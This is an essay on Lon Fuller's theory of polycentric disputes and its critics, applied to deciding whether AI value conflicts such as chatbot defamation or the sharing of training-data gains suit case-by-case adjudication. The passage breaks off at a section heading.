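# Which value conflicts raised by AI systems can be settled case by case and which cannot

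## Case-by-case decision and polycentric disputes

People who build AI systems, use them or live with their effects often disagree about how the systems should behave. Such a disagreement is a value conflict when each side appeals to something worth caring about, such as one person's reputation and other people's access to information. To settle one, a judge can hear both sides and rule, a company can set a policy, a legislature can pass a statute, or the parties can bargain. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1978) described which disputes suit a judge and which do not, and his account is a useful starting point for choosing how to settle a conflict about AI.

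Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a local builder, and it falsely replies that the builder once went to prison for fraud. The builder loses work and demands compensation for defamation, the legal wrong of publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation. The developer points to the warning under every reply, and adds that a chatbot that refused to discuss named people would be of little use to anyone hiring a builder. Both positions have some merit, but the dispute is small enough for the two sides to argue. An impartial person could decide it after hearing a day or two of evidence about whether the statement was false, who read it, and what the developer had done to prevent such errors.

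Suppose the dispute is about how much of the money AI systems earn should go to each of the millions of people whose books, journalism, forum posts and computer code developers use to train them. (Copyright suits raise parts of this question, between particular plaintiffs and developers.) If an arbitrator gives newspapers a high rate per article, the developer may use less journalism and more forum posts, which makes the forum writers' contribution worth more. It may also raise its subscription price, and then users, many of them writers too, pay part of the award. A lower rate would have different effects. The arbitrator cannot set any group's share without knowing what the others should get.

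### How developers shape what AI systems do

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program whose responses depend on a vast set of numbers that training adjusts. To carry out a ruling, developers change the model's behaviour indirectly rather than by editing those numbers one by one.

AI developers write down principles for how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own a model specification. Developers also train models on feedback. People or another AI model grade the outputs of the model in training, and the training process then makes the favoured kind of output more likely. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey by lawyers and computer scientists, describes the usual practice as using human and AI feedback to measure outputs against specifications, which the developers typically write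 themselves. Some systems also retrieve the specification and reason about it before they answer.

A developer can also collect requests, pair each with the answer it wants, and train the model to produce similar answers. Each of these examples is already close to a decided case, because it describes a situation and what somebody judged to be right in it. Kolt and colleagues point to researchers who take this resemblance seriously and are building stores of earlier decisions to guide what AI systems do later. A store that holds scenarios together with people's judgments on how an AI should act in each is a case repository.

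Whichever method a developer uses, someone has already made a choice about values, and Kolt and colleagues complain that these choices are often opaque and get little public scrutiny. The process gives the builder no right to be heard before the developer decides how its model should talk about people's criminal records.

### How precedent works

Case-by-case settlement means deciding concrete cases one at a time and letting earlier decisions guide later ones. An earlier decision that guides or binds later ones is a precedent, and lawyers call the practice of following precedents *stare decisis*.

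The builder's complaint shows how case-by-case decision works. Suppose the arbitrator rules for the builder, explaining that the developer had received a complaint about the same statement a month before and had done nothing. A dentist then brings a similar case, with a false reply and an ignored complaint. The same reason applies, so the dentist wins after a short hearing. Next, a politician complains about a comic story, written by the chatbot at a user's request, in which the politician goes to jail. The arbitrator can distinguish this case, which means declining to follow the earlier rulings because of a relevant difference. Here, the difference is that no sensible reader would mistake the story for a report. A fourth complainant never contacted the developer, so the arbitrator has to say whether the ignored complaint was essential to the first ruling or just made it easier.

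After a few dozen such cases, the rulings form a fairly detailed body of rules about false statements by chatbots, though no one drafted it. This method works only if each ruling leaves the right answers to the other cases mostly unchanged. The dentist's claim, for example, is no stronger or weaker because the builder collected damages.

### Adjudication as a guaranteed hearing

Fuller circulated a first version of his paper to a discussion group at Harvard Law School in 1957 and revised it in 1959 and 1961. The *Harvard Law Review* published it only in December 1978, some months after his death. Allison (1994), in *Fuller's Analysis of Polycentric Disputes and the Limits of Adjudication*, notes that Fuller had distributed the paper widely before it was published, and that its analysis of the limits of courts was influential in both England and North America.

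Fuller defined adjudication by the assurance that each disputant can offer proofs and reasoned arguments, rather than by the impartiality of the judge. Judges at a livestock fair and baseball umpires are also supposed to be impartial, but they don't have to let anyone present a case. The rules of courts, administrative tribunals and arbitration boards guarantee disputants that chance. Impartiality follows from the guarantee, because arguments must be heard with an open mind. They must also appeal to a principle. Someone who claims a right to a thing, instead of just saying "Give me that!" as a plea or a threat, has accepted that others can test the claim against some standard.

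By this definition, much of the judging in AI training is closer to judging at a livestock fair. A paid rater who picks the better of two replies may be completely fair, but the people the replies affect have no right to address the rater.

Elections and contracts also let people take part, but in a different way. A citizen can campaign, but the system guarantees only the vote, and nobody has to listen to the campaign. Fuller remarked that a voter who falls asleep in front of the television does not deserve the blame due to a judge who sleeps through counsel's arguments. This difference affects what people can fairly demand of the result. When a farmer with too many potatoes trades some for onions, the trade needs no justification except that it benefits both traders. An election result can stand simply because the majority wanted it. But when people can take part in a decision only by presenting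 proofs and arguments, a ruling that makes no pretence to rationality makes the hearing a farce. Adjudication therefore has to be rational in a way that bargains and votes do not, and Fuller saw this as both its strength and its weakness.

His test, which follows from the definition, is whether the affected parties' proofs and arguments would still mean anything if a judge were given the task. In the builder's case they clearly would. The builder can prove the statement false, the developer can prove what precautions it took, and the arbitrator can say which proof mattered and why.

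### Paintings, prices and football players

Fuller's best example of a task that fails the test is dividing paintings under a will. A wealthy woman named Timken died in New York and left a miscellaneous collection to the Metropolitan Museum and the National Gallery "in equal shares", without saying which museum should get which painting. Lawyers arguing this in court would struggle to know where to begin. If the National Gallery gets the Renoir, it may care less about the Cézanne and more about the Bellows. An argument about the Cézanne is therefore worth little until someone has placed the Renoir, and the right place for the Renoir depends on where the others go. A judge would be tempted to mediate, or to use the old method for brothers who inherit, in which one divides and the other picks. In the actual case, a lawyer for one of the museums told the court that the two were good friends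 and would work it out.

Fuller called a task like this polycentric, meaning that it involves many linked decisions, where settling one changes the right answer to the others.

He then imagined a socialist government whose courts set all wages and prices through ordinary hearings. The courts would be too slow, but he thought this a smaller problem than the way prices depend on one another. If the price of aluminium rises, demand changes for dozens of kinds of steel and plastic, and for woods and other metals, so their proper prices change too, each with further effects. A football team raises the same difficulty on a small scale. Playing Jones at quarterback affects the other ten players differently from playing him at left end. A hearing on whether Jones deserves to be quarterback would have to treat the rest of the team as fixed, even though the decision would rearrange it.

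Fuller's own text does not support an emphasis on the number of parties. Aligica and Tarko (2012), in *Polycentricity*, a history of the concept, summarise his position roughly as saying that the more parties an issue affects, the likelier a court is to go wrong. But the Timken dispute had two parties, and a dispute with a million parties can be simple. If a developer has overcharged each of a million subscribers by the same ten dollars, one hearing can settle the matter, because the answer for one subscriber is the answer for all of them.

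Fuller granted that the number of people affected by a decision matters, but he thought it mattered more that different decisions can affect different people. He compared this kind of dispute to a spider web. A pull on one strand spreads tension through the web in a complicated pattern, and a pull twice as hard changes the pattern instead of simply doubling each tension, most obviously if a weak strand snaps. In the same way, a rise of three cents a pound in the price of aluminium would affect one set of people, and a rise of four or five cents might affect a different set. This is a serious problem for a hearing, because a judge has to know whom to hear before ruling, and here the answer depends on the ruling.

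The dispute over training gains is highly polycentric, because each way of sharing the gains affects different parties. Paying for every word would make prolific forum posters major claimants. Paying only for published books and articles would exclude them, and would probably set publishers against their own freelance writers. A levy on subscriptions would make customers parties to the dispute. An arbitrator therefore could not list the affected parties first and then work through the list.

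### Hidden links and flexible precedent

None of this sorts disputes into two clean piles. Fuller held that polycentricity is a matter of degree and that almost every problem before a court contains some of it, often out of sight. (Later critics made much of this point, since ordinary lawsuits also affect people who are not in court.)

In his example, someone injured at a railway crossing sues the railway, and the court holds that the railway was negligent because it had not built an underpass there. This crossing is no different from the others on the line, so the ruling in effect calls for underpasses at all of them. Suppose that building them all would cause more deaths, through blasting accidents for example, than would occur if the line had only the familiar "Stop, Look & Listen" signs. The court thought it was declaring the rights of two parties, but it would also have made a bad safety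 decision for the whole line. The workers who would die in the blasting had no part in the case, and there is no obvious way to include them in a suit between one injured person and one railway.

Precedent connects the crossings, and it connects complaints about the chatbot too. If the arbitrator rules that the developer should have blocked every statement about a named person's criminal record, the developer will have to apply that rule to all its users, and a tenant checking on a landlord with a real conviction will get no answer. So even the builder's complaint is somewhat polycentric. Fuller put the limit of adjudication at the point where polycentric elements become "so significant and predominant" that the hearing no longer serves its purpose, a test that leaves a good deal to judgment.

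The range of disputes a court can safely handle depends on how it treats its own past decisions. If judges read precedents liberally and restate them when unforeseen problems arise, a series of cases can account for connections that no single case revealed. Fuller described this as a collaboration spread out over time. A later court that had the blasting figures could restate the underpass ruling as a duty to take whatever precaution saves the most lives at a given crossing. Judges who hold to the letter of the first ruling cannot revise it this way, so they can safely handle a narrower range of disputes.

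The correction works only if the hidden effects show up in later cases, and with AI they may not. A railway that has begun to dig will have reason to bring its accident figures to court, but the tenant who gets no answer about the landlord may never learn that there was anything to complain of.

### Managerial direction and contract

For problems too polycentric for a judge, Fuller could see only two suitable methods: managerial direction and contract, which he also called reciprocity.

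Under managerial direction, one authority settles the dispute and can adjust all the linked points together. A football coach, for example, picks a whole team, watches it play, and moves several people at once if it plays badly, rather than judging Jones's claim to be quarterback in isolation. No one owes the players a reasoned judgment on each position. A developer acts in much the same way when it revises its entire model specification, trading caution in one place for openness in another.

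Under contract, the parties make the adjustments themselves. The two museums can propose a package, such as the Renoir for the Cézanne and the Bellows, and keep changing it until both prefer signing to negotiating further. They know their own preferences and do not have to justify the result on general grounds. Most economies settle the price of aluminium through a market, which is made up of very many such contracts.

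Managerial direction and contract are only two of the nine items in Fuller's longest list of what he called principles of social ordering, which Atiyah reproduces in *Book Review*, a 1983 discussion of Fuller's collected essays. The others are adjudication, custom, property, officially declared law, voting, mediation and tossing a coin. Fuller sorted them roughly into those that work "vertically", from above, and those that work "horizontally", between equals. Managerial direction is vertical and contract is horizontal, so the shorter list has one of each. It omits voting and enacted law, although a legislature is an obvious candidate to divide the gains from training.

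### Where the word came from, and its other meaning

Fuller took the idea of a polycentric task from *The Logic of Liberty* (1951) by Michael Polanyi, a chemist and social theorist. Fuller's spider web is recognisably based on Polanyi's illustration, a framework of rods joined at their ends. *Markets as 'causal spread'* (Club Troppo, 2020) describes the illustration. When the top joint is fixed to something solid and a weight is hung from the frame, the stress in each rod depends directly or indirectly on all the others. Calculating these stresses is laborious, though Polanyi gave a method for approximating them on paper, one joint at a time. The frame itself settles at once, because each rod responds to its neighbours.

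Polanyi and Fuller drew different lessons from the picture. *Michael Polanyi and Spontaneous Order, 1941-1951* (Jacobs, 1997) traces how Polanyi came to hold that some tasks can be managed only by mutual adjustment, if at all. He estimated that placing 100,000 businesses under central control would cut production to one hundred-thousandth of its former rate. Fuller, by contrast, recommended managerial direction. The difference in scale probably reconciles the two views, since Polanyi accepted that planning is usually the more efficient way to order a small group, and the coach in Fuller's example has only eleven positions to fill. Neither had occasion to consider whether the linked choices in a large AI system's behaviour are more like a team or an economy.

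They also viewed courts differently. One of Polanyi's favourite examples of successful mutual adjustment was the common law, the law that judges build up through their decisions. As Jacobs reports it, each judge consults earlier decisions, statute and the drift of public opinion, then reaches a decision that later judges adjust to in turn. Fuller used the concept of polycentricity to identify what courts do badly. The two views are compatible, because Polanyi had generations of judges in mind and Fuller was thinking mainly of what a court can take into account in one hearing. Fuller's remarks on flexible precedent connect the two views.

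Since the 1960s "polycentric" has had another meaning, which is now probably more common. In 1961 the political scientist Vincent Ostrom, with Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, applied the word to American metropolitan areas, where cities, counties and special districts overlap. They used it to mean "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other" (quoted in McGinnis 2015, *Recognizing Varieties of Polycentric Governance*). Ostrom's *Polycentricity* (1972) added that the independent elements adjust to one another within a general system of rules. Scholars in this tradition often find such arrangements attractive, and they have some evidence for this view. Aligica and Tarko describe a series of studies of American police services, begun in Indianapolis, in which areas with a mix of small, medium and large departments generally outperformed cities with only one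 or two large ones.

Polycentric governance is a way of distributing authority, whereas Fuller's polycentricity is a property of the problem that the authority has to solve. To avoid confusing the two, this report calls a value conflict about AI an interdependent conflict if it is polycentric in Fuller's sense to a degree that matters. One company's policy team can face an interdependent conflict even when it has no rival authority, and a dozen regulators with overlapping powers can spend years on a dispute that is no more interdependent than the builder's complaint.

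## The critics of Fuller's test and what survives

### Links in ordinary lawsuits

Fuller admitted that nearly every lawsuit contains hidden links, so it is hard to see why links should keep a dispute out of court. John Allison, in *Fuller's Analysis of Polycentric Disputes and the Limits of Adjudication*, argued that polycentric disputes are more common than Fuller recognised, at least in administrative law, which governs the decisions of public officials. Theil argued in *Polycentricity – A Fatal Objection to the Adjudication of Environmental Rights?* (2015) that they are common outside government too. When a carmaker and its dealers agree on a price, for example, that price changes the sales and costs they started from. Theil concluded that polycentricity is a problem for every way of making decisions. Lawyers nevertheless tend to raise it against courts that rule on human rights or the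 environment, and seldom against courts that rule on tax or contracts.

Public money links disputes in the same way. *Enforcing Human Rights Incrementally*, a review of Jeff King's book on social rights, points out that fair trials and elections cost the state money, just as social rights such as a right to health care do, though lawyers sometimes treat civil rights as nearly free. A ruling that every defendant must have a lawyer therefore takes money from something else, and the judge will not hear from the people who lose it.

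Fuller treated polycentricity as a matter of degree, so his test does not exclude every dispute with outside effects. A test that did would leave the courts with no cases to hear. Roach (2016), in *Polycentricity and Queue Jumping in Public Law Remedies*, notes that most commentators nonetheless read Fuller as hostile to courts that order complex remedies, and argues for the more moderate reading.

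The moderate reading is right about Fuller, but it leaves a judge to work out how much is too much. Tax law offers some help. A ruling on one deduction can change the government's revenue and the behaviour of thousands of firms, yet few people think tax cases are unfit for a judge. In *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation*, Abram Chayes (1976) could find no large group of American federal cases, apart from tax and personal injury, that still resembled the traditional lawsuit. He attributed the resemblance in tax cases to the kind of claim a taxpayer makes and to the institutions around the court: a detailed code, an agency that writes rules under it, specialist lawyers and an expert committee in Congress.

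Those institutions settle most of the polycentric questions. Congress has already traded off tax rates against deductions, so the judge only has to decide whether a particular taxpayer falls under a particular provision. If the ruling causes a revenue shortfall, Congress can amend the tax code. Most disputes in a polycentric subject can therefore be suited to adjudication, provided that another institution has settled the interdependent questions and can revise its answers later.

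The same division of work is possible for AI. Suppose a developer's model specification forbids its chatbot to state that a private person has a criminal record unless it can point to a source. To write that rule, the developer had to weigh the builder's reputation against the tenant's safety, along with much else. Two sides can argue in an afternoon about whether the developer broke the rule in the builder's case.

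None of this helps a judge divide the Timken paintings or the gains from training, because no code exists for either and the judge would have to write one.

### Judges as managers

Chayes also challenged Fuller more directly, arguing that American judges were already handling the kind of dispute Fuller thought they could not. In the traditional picture, a lawsuit sets two sides against each other over something that has already happened. The remedy follows from the wrong, the judgment affects only the parties, and the judge stays passive until it is time to rule. Chayes conceded that this picture exaggerated even past practice, but he thought it was plainly false of much of what federal trial judges were doing by the 1970s.

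In what Chayes called public law litigation, the complaint is about how a public policy works. People sue over segregated schools, conditions in prisons, or discrimination in hiring. The parties are numerous and change as the case goes on, and the evidence is largely about what will happen under one plan or another. If the plaintiffs win, the judge issues a decree that tells the school system or prison how to operate and then supervises it, often for years. (Lawyers often call such an order a structural injunction.)

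The judge rarely writes the decree alone. Typically the court asks the parties to agree on a draft, or asks one side to prepare it. The parties have good reason to bargain, because the judge will decide whatever they leave open and may choose something they both dislike. The judge can also appoint outsiders (experts, advisory committees, and masters) to gather information and propose terms. In Atlanta, the court sent disagreements over a school desegregation plan to a committee of Black and white members, and would hear a dispute only after the committee certified that it could not resolve it. In Louisville, the judge drafted the plan in an informal working conference with school officials and the plaintiffs' lawyer, without formal hearings.

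Courts can also consider the interests of people outside the case. Chayes cites a pollution suit against the Reserve Mining Company in which a federal appeals court weighed the environmental damage against the harm an order would do to the plant's workers and the surrounding area. The court refused the order, although the company was clearly breaking the law. Not all of this was new, since federal judges had reorganised more than 1,000 railroads between 1870 and 1933.

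Fuller had an answer to this. In Theil's summary, he expected a judge facing a polycentric problem to produce results nobody intended, consult some outsiders and not others, assume unproved facts, and recast the problem as something more familiar. The Louisville conference looks much like this. Chayes, who had read Fuller's paper in manuscript, reports that Fuller called such work parasitic. On this view, judges who manage schools rely on the moral authority that courts earned by deciding ordinary cases on the arguments. They can safely do this a little, but doing it too much would exhaust that authority.

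Fuller and Chayes disagree less than they seem to. Chayes describes the judge in these cases as a "policy planner and manager" and lists a negotiated remedy among their defining features. Managerial direction and contract were the two methods Fuller recommended for polycentric problems. Chayes therefore showed that managing and bargaining can take place in court, not that a judge can solve such problems by listening to proofs and arguments. Roach's suggestion that courts approach polycentric issues cautiously, by relying on negotiation among the parties, fits both men's views.

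An arbitration panel for AI disputes that can only hear two sides and award money has none of the powers Chayes described. To handle the training-gains dispute the way a federal judge handled a school system, the panel would need to bring in missing parties, hire its own experts, make the developer negotiate, and keep the case open for years.

Even with those powers, judges had an uneven record. Chayes presented his article as preliminary hypotheses based on impressionistic evidence. In his assessment, court-ordered redrawing of legislative districts had worked reasonably well, the results of school desegregation were "at best mixed", and some celebrated attempts to reform state institutions looked likely to fail. When a decree required a lot of money, the court had little basis for comparing that need with other claims on public funds.

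The difference may arise because judges have a standard they can apply to districts, though Chayes does not offer this explanation. Anyone can check by counting whether two districts have roughly equal populations, and a legislature can choose among a great many maps that meet that standard. A judge cannot use a similar count to decide whether a mental hospital is well run.

Syrett observes in *Revisiting the competence question in judicial review of resource allocation* that judicial review of how officials ration scarce welfare resources, including health care, has become relatively common in recent decades despite old doubts about judges' competence. This shows demand for such review but is weak evidence that it succeeds. Reviewing an allocation is also a smaller task than making one, because a judge can decide whether a health authority considered a patient's medical evidence without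 having to divide the budget.

### Brown and Urgenda

Theil tests Fuller's account against *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the US Supreme Court held racial segregation in public schools unconstitutional. The case formally concerned the schooling of a few named children, but the ruling in effect struck down every state law that required segregated schools. Theil argues that Fuller would have to say the court exceeded its judicial power, even though the ruling was morally right and other institutions had failed the people who brought the case.

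That reading gives too much weight to the number of people the ruling affected. Whether a state may separate pupils by race has the same answer for every child, and one child's victory doesn't weaken another's claim. The same is true of a million subscribers who have each paid the same overcharge. Lawyers for both sides were also able to argue the segregation question.

The mixed results came from desegregating actual school districts, which is a different task. Moving some pupils to a new school changes the number of places left there, the bus routes, and the racial balance of the schools those pupils leave. The plaintiffs may also disagree with each other. Chayes recounts that in Norwalk, Connecticut, Black and Puerto Rican parents belonged to a single class of plaintiffs and then split over whether to continue an integration plan that bused only minority pupils.

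So *Brown* refutes Fuller only if the right and the remedy are one dispute. A defender of Theil could fairly answer that a right to attend an integrated school is of little use to a child whose school board does nothing. Judges redesigned school districts largely because the officials responsible for doing so would not. That is a strong argument for letting judges try, but it is no evidence that they would do it well.

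In the other test case, the Hague District Court ordered the Netherlands in 2015 to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 25% below their 1990 level by 2020. The Urgenda Foundation had argued under ordinary Dutch tort law that the state owed its citizens protection from climate change. Higher Dutch courts upheld the order.

Choosing how to cut emissions is an extremely polycentric task. Tighter limits on traffic would reduce the cuts needed from power stations, and cheaper clean power would change what the government should ask of factories. The court set only a total and a date, and left the government to choose the measures.

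The total itself is harder to defend against Fuller. A cut of 25% may require measures that a cut of 20% does not, and these may fall on people who would otherwise have lost nothing, much as a bigger rise in the price of aluminium affects different buyers. The judges could not have invited all those people to the hearing, but they could hear evidence on how dangerous warming is and on the least a state must do about it. A court that uses such evidence to set a minimum, and leaves anything beyond that to others, relies on arguments the parties can make.

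A panel hearing complaints about a chatbot could work the same way. It might order the developer to bring the chatbot's false accusations of crime below a stated rate within six months. The developer could choose among more refusals, better checking against public records, and human review of risky replies. If the panel ordered more refusals, it would be deciding the tenant's case without hearing from any tenants.

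### The alternatives also leave people out

Fuller's critics fairly object to his standard, because he described in detail how a hearing goes wrong but said much less about how management or bargaining does. Theil points out that people who decide by other methods also guess at facts, affect people they have not consulted, and force new problems into familiar categories. Theil also reads Fuller as counting legislatures among the bargaining methods, because legislators negotiate and trade too. On that reading, the comparison should include legislatures and their faults.

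Chayes wrote that to assume Congress somehow represents everyone with a stake in how a policy is applied is to "impose democratic theory by brute force on observed institutional behavior". A legislature can balance competing interests but cannot look at particular situations, while officials do look at them but are already committed to particular policies. A judge can to some extent both balance interests and look at particular situations, and must respond when someone with a grievance files a suit. The opposing parties have strong reasons to find information and to challenge each other's, and what they find reaches the judge without passing through layers of officials.

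AI developers have a similar mix of strengths and faults. A policy team that studies millions of conversations knows far more than an arbitrator about how a new rule will affect users, and it can rewrite the whole specification at once. But it works for a company with a product to sell. The builder is not a customer, and the company doesn't have to answer any letters the builder sends.

Even so, these methods may not all be equally bad. Theil finds no clear evidence that courts handle polycentric questions worse than the alternatives do, but this doesn't show that courts handle them equally well. There is at least one reason to expect a difference, which is that a judge ordinarily has to wait for somebody to bring a case, while a coach who sees the new line-up failing can change it at half-time. The judges Chayes describes avoided this limit only by keeping control of the dispute after they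 had ruled, as a manager would.

Fuller's main complaint was that a judge, unlike a manager, owes the parties a decision based on their proofs and arguments. A ruling that depends on a private conversation with an expert fails to meet that obligation, even if the ruling is correct. Comparing courts with legislatures doesn't answer this objection, but it does mean that anyone arguing for an alternative to a hearing must show both that the hearing is defective and that the alternative would do better.

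### People whom the other institutions ignore

In the segregated states, officials used many methods to keep Black citizens from registering to vote. Telling the families in *Brown* to take their case to the legislature meant sending them to a body that others had elected. Theil notes that even the most persuasive critics of judicial review want judges to defer to elected lawmakers only if citizens have a roughly equal part in choosing those lawmakers. Markets do not solve the problem either, because people with little to offer get little in a bargain. Chayes makes the same argument for prisoners and patients in mental institutions, who have no other access to political power.

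A Philadelphia case shows what happens when this forum closes. Residents and community organisations sued over police brutality, with evidence of more than 40 incidents. The trial judge found that these were not isolated and ordered city police officials to draft a procedure for handling complaints. The plaintiffs and the police department negotiated one, and it took effect while the city appealed. The Supreme Court struck it down in *Rizzo v. Goode* (1976). The Court was willing to accept that 19 of the incidents violated the Constitution but, as Chayes reads the opinion, treated them as 19 claims by individual victims against individual officers. Chayes called separate suits an "illusory redress" for violence of this kind. Treating the incidents as single cases made each one easy to adjudicate but left the pattern of violence unaddressed.

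This is the strongest objection to Fuller, because he wrote as though a suitable manager or a fair bargain would be available whenever a court turned a dispute away, and sometimes neither is.

Still, courts also shut people out. Critics of health care rulings complain of queue jumping, the problem that gives Roach's article its title. A patient who sues may get treatment ahead of others who are just as ill but did not sue. Those who sue may also have their own purposes. According to Chayes, the case that led to the restructuring of Alabama's mental health facilities on the ground that patients had a right to treatment began with disgruntled employees trying to stop budget cuts. Staff and patients both wanted better-funded hospitals, but they would not have agreed on everything.

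Chayes accepts that the weak, the poor and the unorganised are the least likely to come forward, but replies that they are unlikely to do better in any other process. A judge can at least look for them, by notifying a sample of a large group to find out whether its members disagree, appointing a guardian to speak for people who have no lawyer, or refusing to go on until a missing party joins. Chayes leaves it to further research whether judges do this often enough without making the case too complicated to finish. Even a judge who heard from every interest would still have to decide how much weight each deserves, and Chayes concedes that the familiar argument for leaving this to Congress is powerful.

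People who contributed to AI training data differ in the same way. A large publisher can negotiate a licence, threaten to sue, and lobby for a statute. Someone who spent ten years answering questions on a gardening forum may be owed a few dollars and has no practical way to claim them. This is a good reason to give forum writers a hearing on whether they are entitled to anything and who should represent them in the negotiations, but not to have an arbitrator set every group's share.

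### The test in comparative form

A judge who takes both Fuller and the critics seriously can do more than accept a dispute or turn it away. In *Judging Social Rights*, King defends a limited and incrementalist role for courts in enforcing social rights, although a reviewer of the book notes that he begins with the formidable objections to such rights, including that judges who enforce them may lack democratic legitimacy. Incrementalism suggests treating polycentricity as a reason to take a smaller step, because a small order disturbs fewer of the linked decisions and is easier for the court to take back. If a health authority has refused a patient a costly drug, an incrementalist judge might order it to reconsider and give reasons. The court can go further if later cases show that the authority is refusing everyone without looking at the evidence.

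Polycentricity should count less against a hearing when a statute or written policy has already settled the linked points, when the judge can set a minimum and leave the rest to others, or when another body can repair the damage from a bad ruling. It should count more when the judge would have to decide all the linked points together, and when mistakes will be hard to notice or undo.

The version of Fuller's test that survives its critics compares adjudication with the available alternatives. A value conflict is a poor candidate for adjudication only when its links are so strong that the parties' proofs and arguments would miss much of what matters, and an existing process would handle those links better without shutting out people who would bear the result. Strong links alone are not enough, because the alternative may be a policy team that never hears from the builder or a legislature that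 has no plans to act. But a hearing does not become able to solve a polycentric problem just because the alternatives exclude people. When a conflict is strongly linked and the people who would bear the result have no voice elsewhere, it is usually better to split it. A judge can decide who has a claim and what minimum they are owed, and order the other side to negotiate the rest with them.

Under this test, the builder's complaint goes to a hearing, because it is only weakly linked to other issues and the builder has no influence over the developer. The division of training gains as a whole does not go to a hearing, but the forum writers' claim to a place in the negotiations does. An arbitrator could uphold that claim without knowing what a newspaper article is worth.

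## How to tell whether a conflict is interdependent

Whoever chooses the process for settling a conflict has to estimate, before anyone has ruled on it, how much it depends on other decisions. Five questions help with the estimate. They come mostly from Fuller's examples, although the list is not his.

1. Would different rulings affect different people?
2. Does a ruling use up something shared?
3. Does the right answer here depend on answers not yet given?
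4. Is there a principle the parties can argue from?
5. Can the decision-maker undo a mistake before others rely on it?

A yes to any of questions 1 to 3 suggests that the conflict is interdependent. A yes to question 4 or 5 makes it safer to decide cases one at a time, even when some links exist.

### Whom a ruling affects and what it uses up

The answer to question 1 is not yes merely because a conflict affects many people. King, quoted by Aligica and Tarko, points out that a contract dispute over a city's water and sewage system could affect millions. But the residents need water whichever side wins, so the judge knows in advance who they are and can let someone speak for them.

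A conflict is interdependent when a different ruling would affect a different set of people. One way to check is to write down three or four rulings a judge might plausibly make and list the winners and losers under each. For example, a hotel might complain that an AI travel assistant never includes it among the five hotels it recommends in a town. An order to add the hotel would remove whichever one was fifth. An order to rank hotels by guest ratings might remove two others, and an order to rank them by price might remove most of the list. The judge can't invite the losers to the hearing, because nobody knows who they are until the ruling. If every ruling affected the same people, the conflict would not be interdependent, and the judge could hear them all.

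The answer to question 2 is also yes for the hotel's complaint, because the assistant recommends only five hotels and each successful claimant takes a place from another. Some shared resources are harder to spot, such as a developer's limited staff for reviewing doubtful replies and users' limited patience for warnings. Each new warning that an arbitrator orders makes people a little less likely to read the others. The answer is no if one claimant's success doesn't affect the next claimant's prospects, as with the builder and the dentist.

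Independent claims can become interdependent as they accumulate. If a chatbot defames a builder and a dentist, their claims are independent as long as the developer can easily pay everyone the chatbot has defamed. Once the developer owes more than it is worth, an award to the builder reduces what the dentist can collect. Insolvency law deals with this by bringing the creditors into one proceeding, and a tribunal for AI complaints would need to recognize when a developer's debts had reached that point.

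### Answers that depend on other answers

Decisions can depend on one another even when nothing is scarce. How frankly a chatbot should discuss drug doses depends on whether the developer will check users' ages. An arbitrator who rules on frankness before the developer decides on age checks has to guess the outcome, and more evidence would not help because nobody has made that decision yet.

If the dependence runs only one way, the remedy is to take the decisions in the right order. Here it runs both ways, because a chatbot that never mentioned doses would have less need to know how old anyone was. A yes to question 3 therefore means that somebody should make the two decisions together, or make one provisionally and come back to it after the other. A no means that the arbitrator can rule now. (Training can also link answers that have nothing else to do with each other, because teaching a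 model one response may change its others.)

### Something to argue from

Fuller borrowed an example from the logician Gottlob Frege to show what a claim in court needs. An accusation requires an accuser, a person accused, someone who hears the accusation, an act, and a principle for condemning the act. Without the principle, the accuser is only expressing displeasure. If the travel assistant's developer had promised to rank hotels by guest ratings, the hotel could argue that the developer broke that promise. With no promise and no applicable law, the hotel has only a wish to be on the list, which every other hotel shares.

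The principle does not have to produce a single answer. *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case from the 1860s, held people liable, even without fault, for damage caused when something they had brought onto their land escaped. *Analogy Reversed* (2021), an article on how judges use past cases, traces how later courts applied it. The House of Lords rejected the claim of a munitions inspector injured by an exploding shell inside a factory, because nothing had escaped from the premises. The Supreme Court of India extended the rule to personal injuries from any hazardous or inherently dangerous activity. The article concludes that a past case does not determine how broadly it applies, and that a judge always has to choose how to frame it. Even so, lawyers on both sides could argue from the case, and an outsider can read the judgments and assess which is better reasoned, which is enough for a yes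 to question 4.

But the principle has to apply to the particular decision. The principle in Mrs Timken's will, "in equal shares", applied to the collection as a whole and gave neither museum a reason to claim the Renoir.

If the two sides have no principle to argue from, a hearing is a poor way to settle their conflict, but that doesn't show the conflict is linked to others. For example, there is no principle for deciding whether a chatbot should use British or American spelling by default, and the choice affects almost nothing else. The developer can just pick one.

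### Undoing a mistake

A developer can withdraw a bad rule about what its chatbot refuses to discuss in its next update, but it cannot recall a model once it has published the weights. Most decisions about AI fall between these two and become harder to reverse over time. For example, a clinic that has built its appointment system around a chatbot's behaviour will have to retrain its staff if that behaviour changes.

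If the answer to question 5 is yes, a case-by-case process can tolerate some interdependence, because later decisions can repair earlier ones. This only helps if repeated repairs bring the whole arrangement closer to a good answer, and sometimes they make it worse. If the answer is no, the arbitrator should rule as narrowly as possible or leave the decision to someone who can study the linked points first.

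### Polanyi's successive adjustment

In *The Logic of Liberty*, Michael Polanyi observed that many linked problems are too hard to calculate exactly but can be solved by approximation. Club Troppo quotes his description of the method, which is to work on a single point and treat all the others as fixed, but only "for that time". In his example of a frame of rods, someone working out the stresses would calculate the first joint as if the rest were settled, then the second using the new figure for the first, and so on to the last. By then the figures for the first joint's neighbours have changed, so they would recalculate each joint in turn and repeat the process until a full round changes hardly anything.

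Polanyi saw this as a model for how independent people coordinate. In a 1941 article, he had already described producers in a market as making "continuously repeated" adjustments to one another, which tend to move resources toward the uses consumers most want.

Case-by-case settlement resembles the way markets adjust, but courts return to a settled point much less often than markets do. *Analogy Reversed* reports that Polanyi took the idea of polycentricity to a significant extent from the common law. Jacobs notes that in 1941 Polanyi called the decisions of successive judges "precisely analogous" to those of producers in one market, but by 1951 he was contrasting the two. Polanyi now wrote that a market serves people's interests of the moment, whereas judging leaves behind a lasting system of legal thought. People can plan around a lasting system, but parts of it will stay the same after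 the circumstances around them have changed.

He also held, in a passage that Aligica and Tarko quote, that this kind of cooperation gives the best possible result if the most competent person decides each step. Simple arithmetic shows that this is not always true.

### Two linked settings

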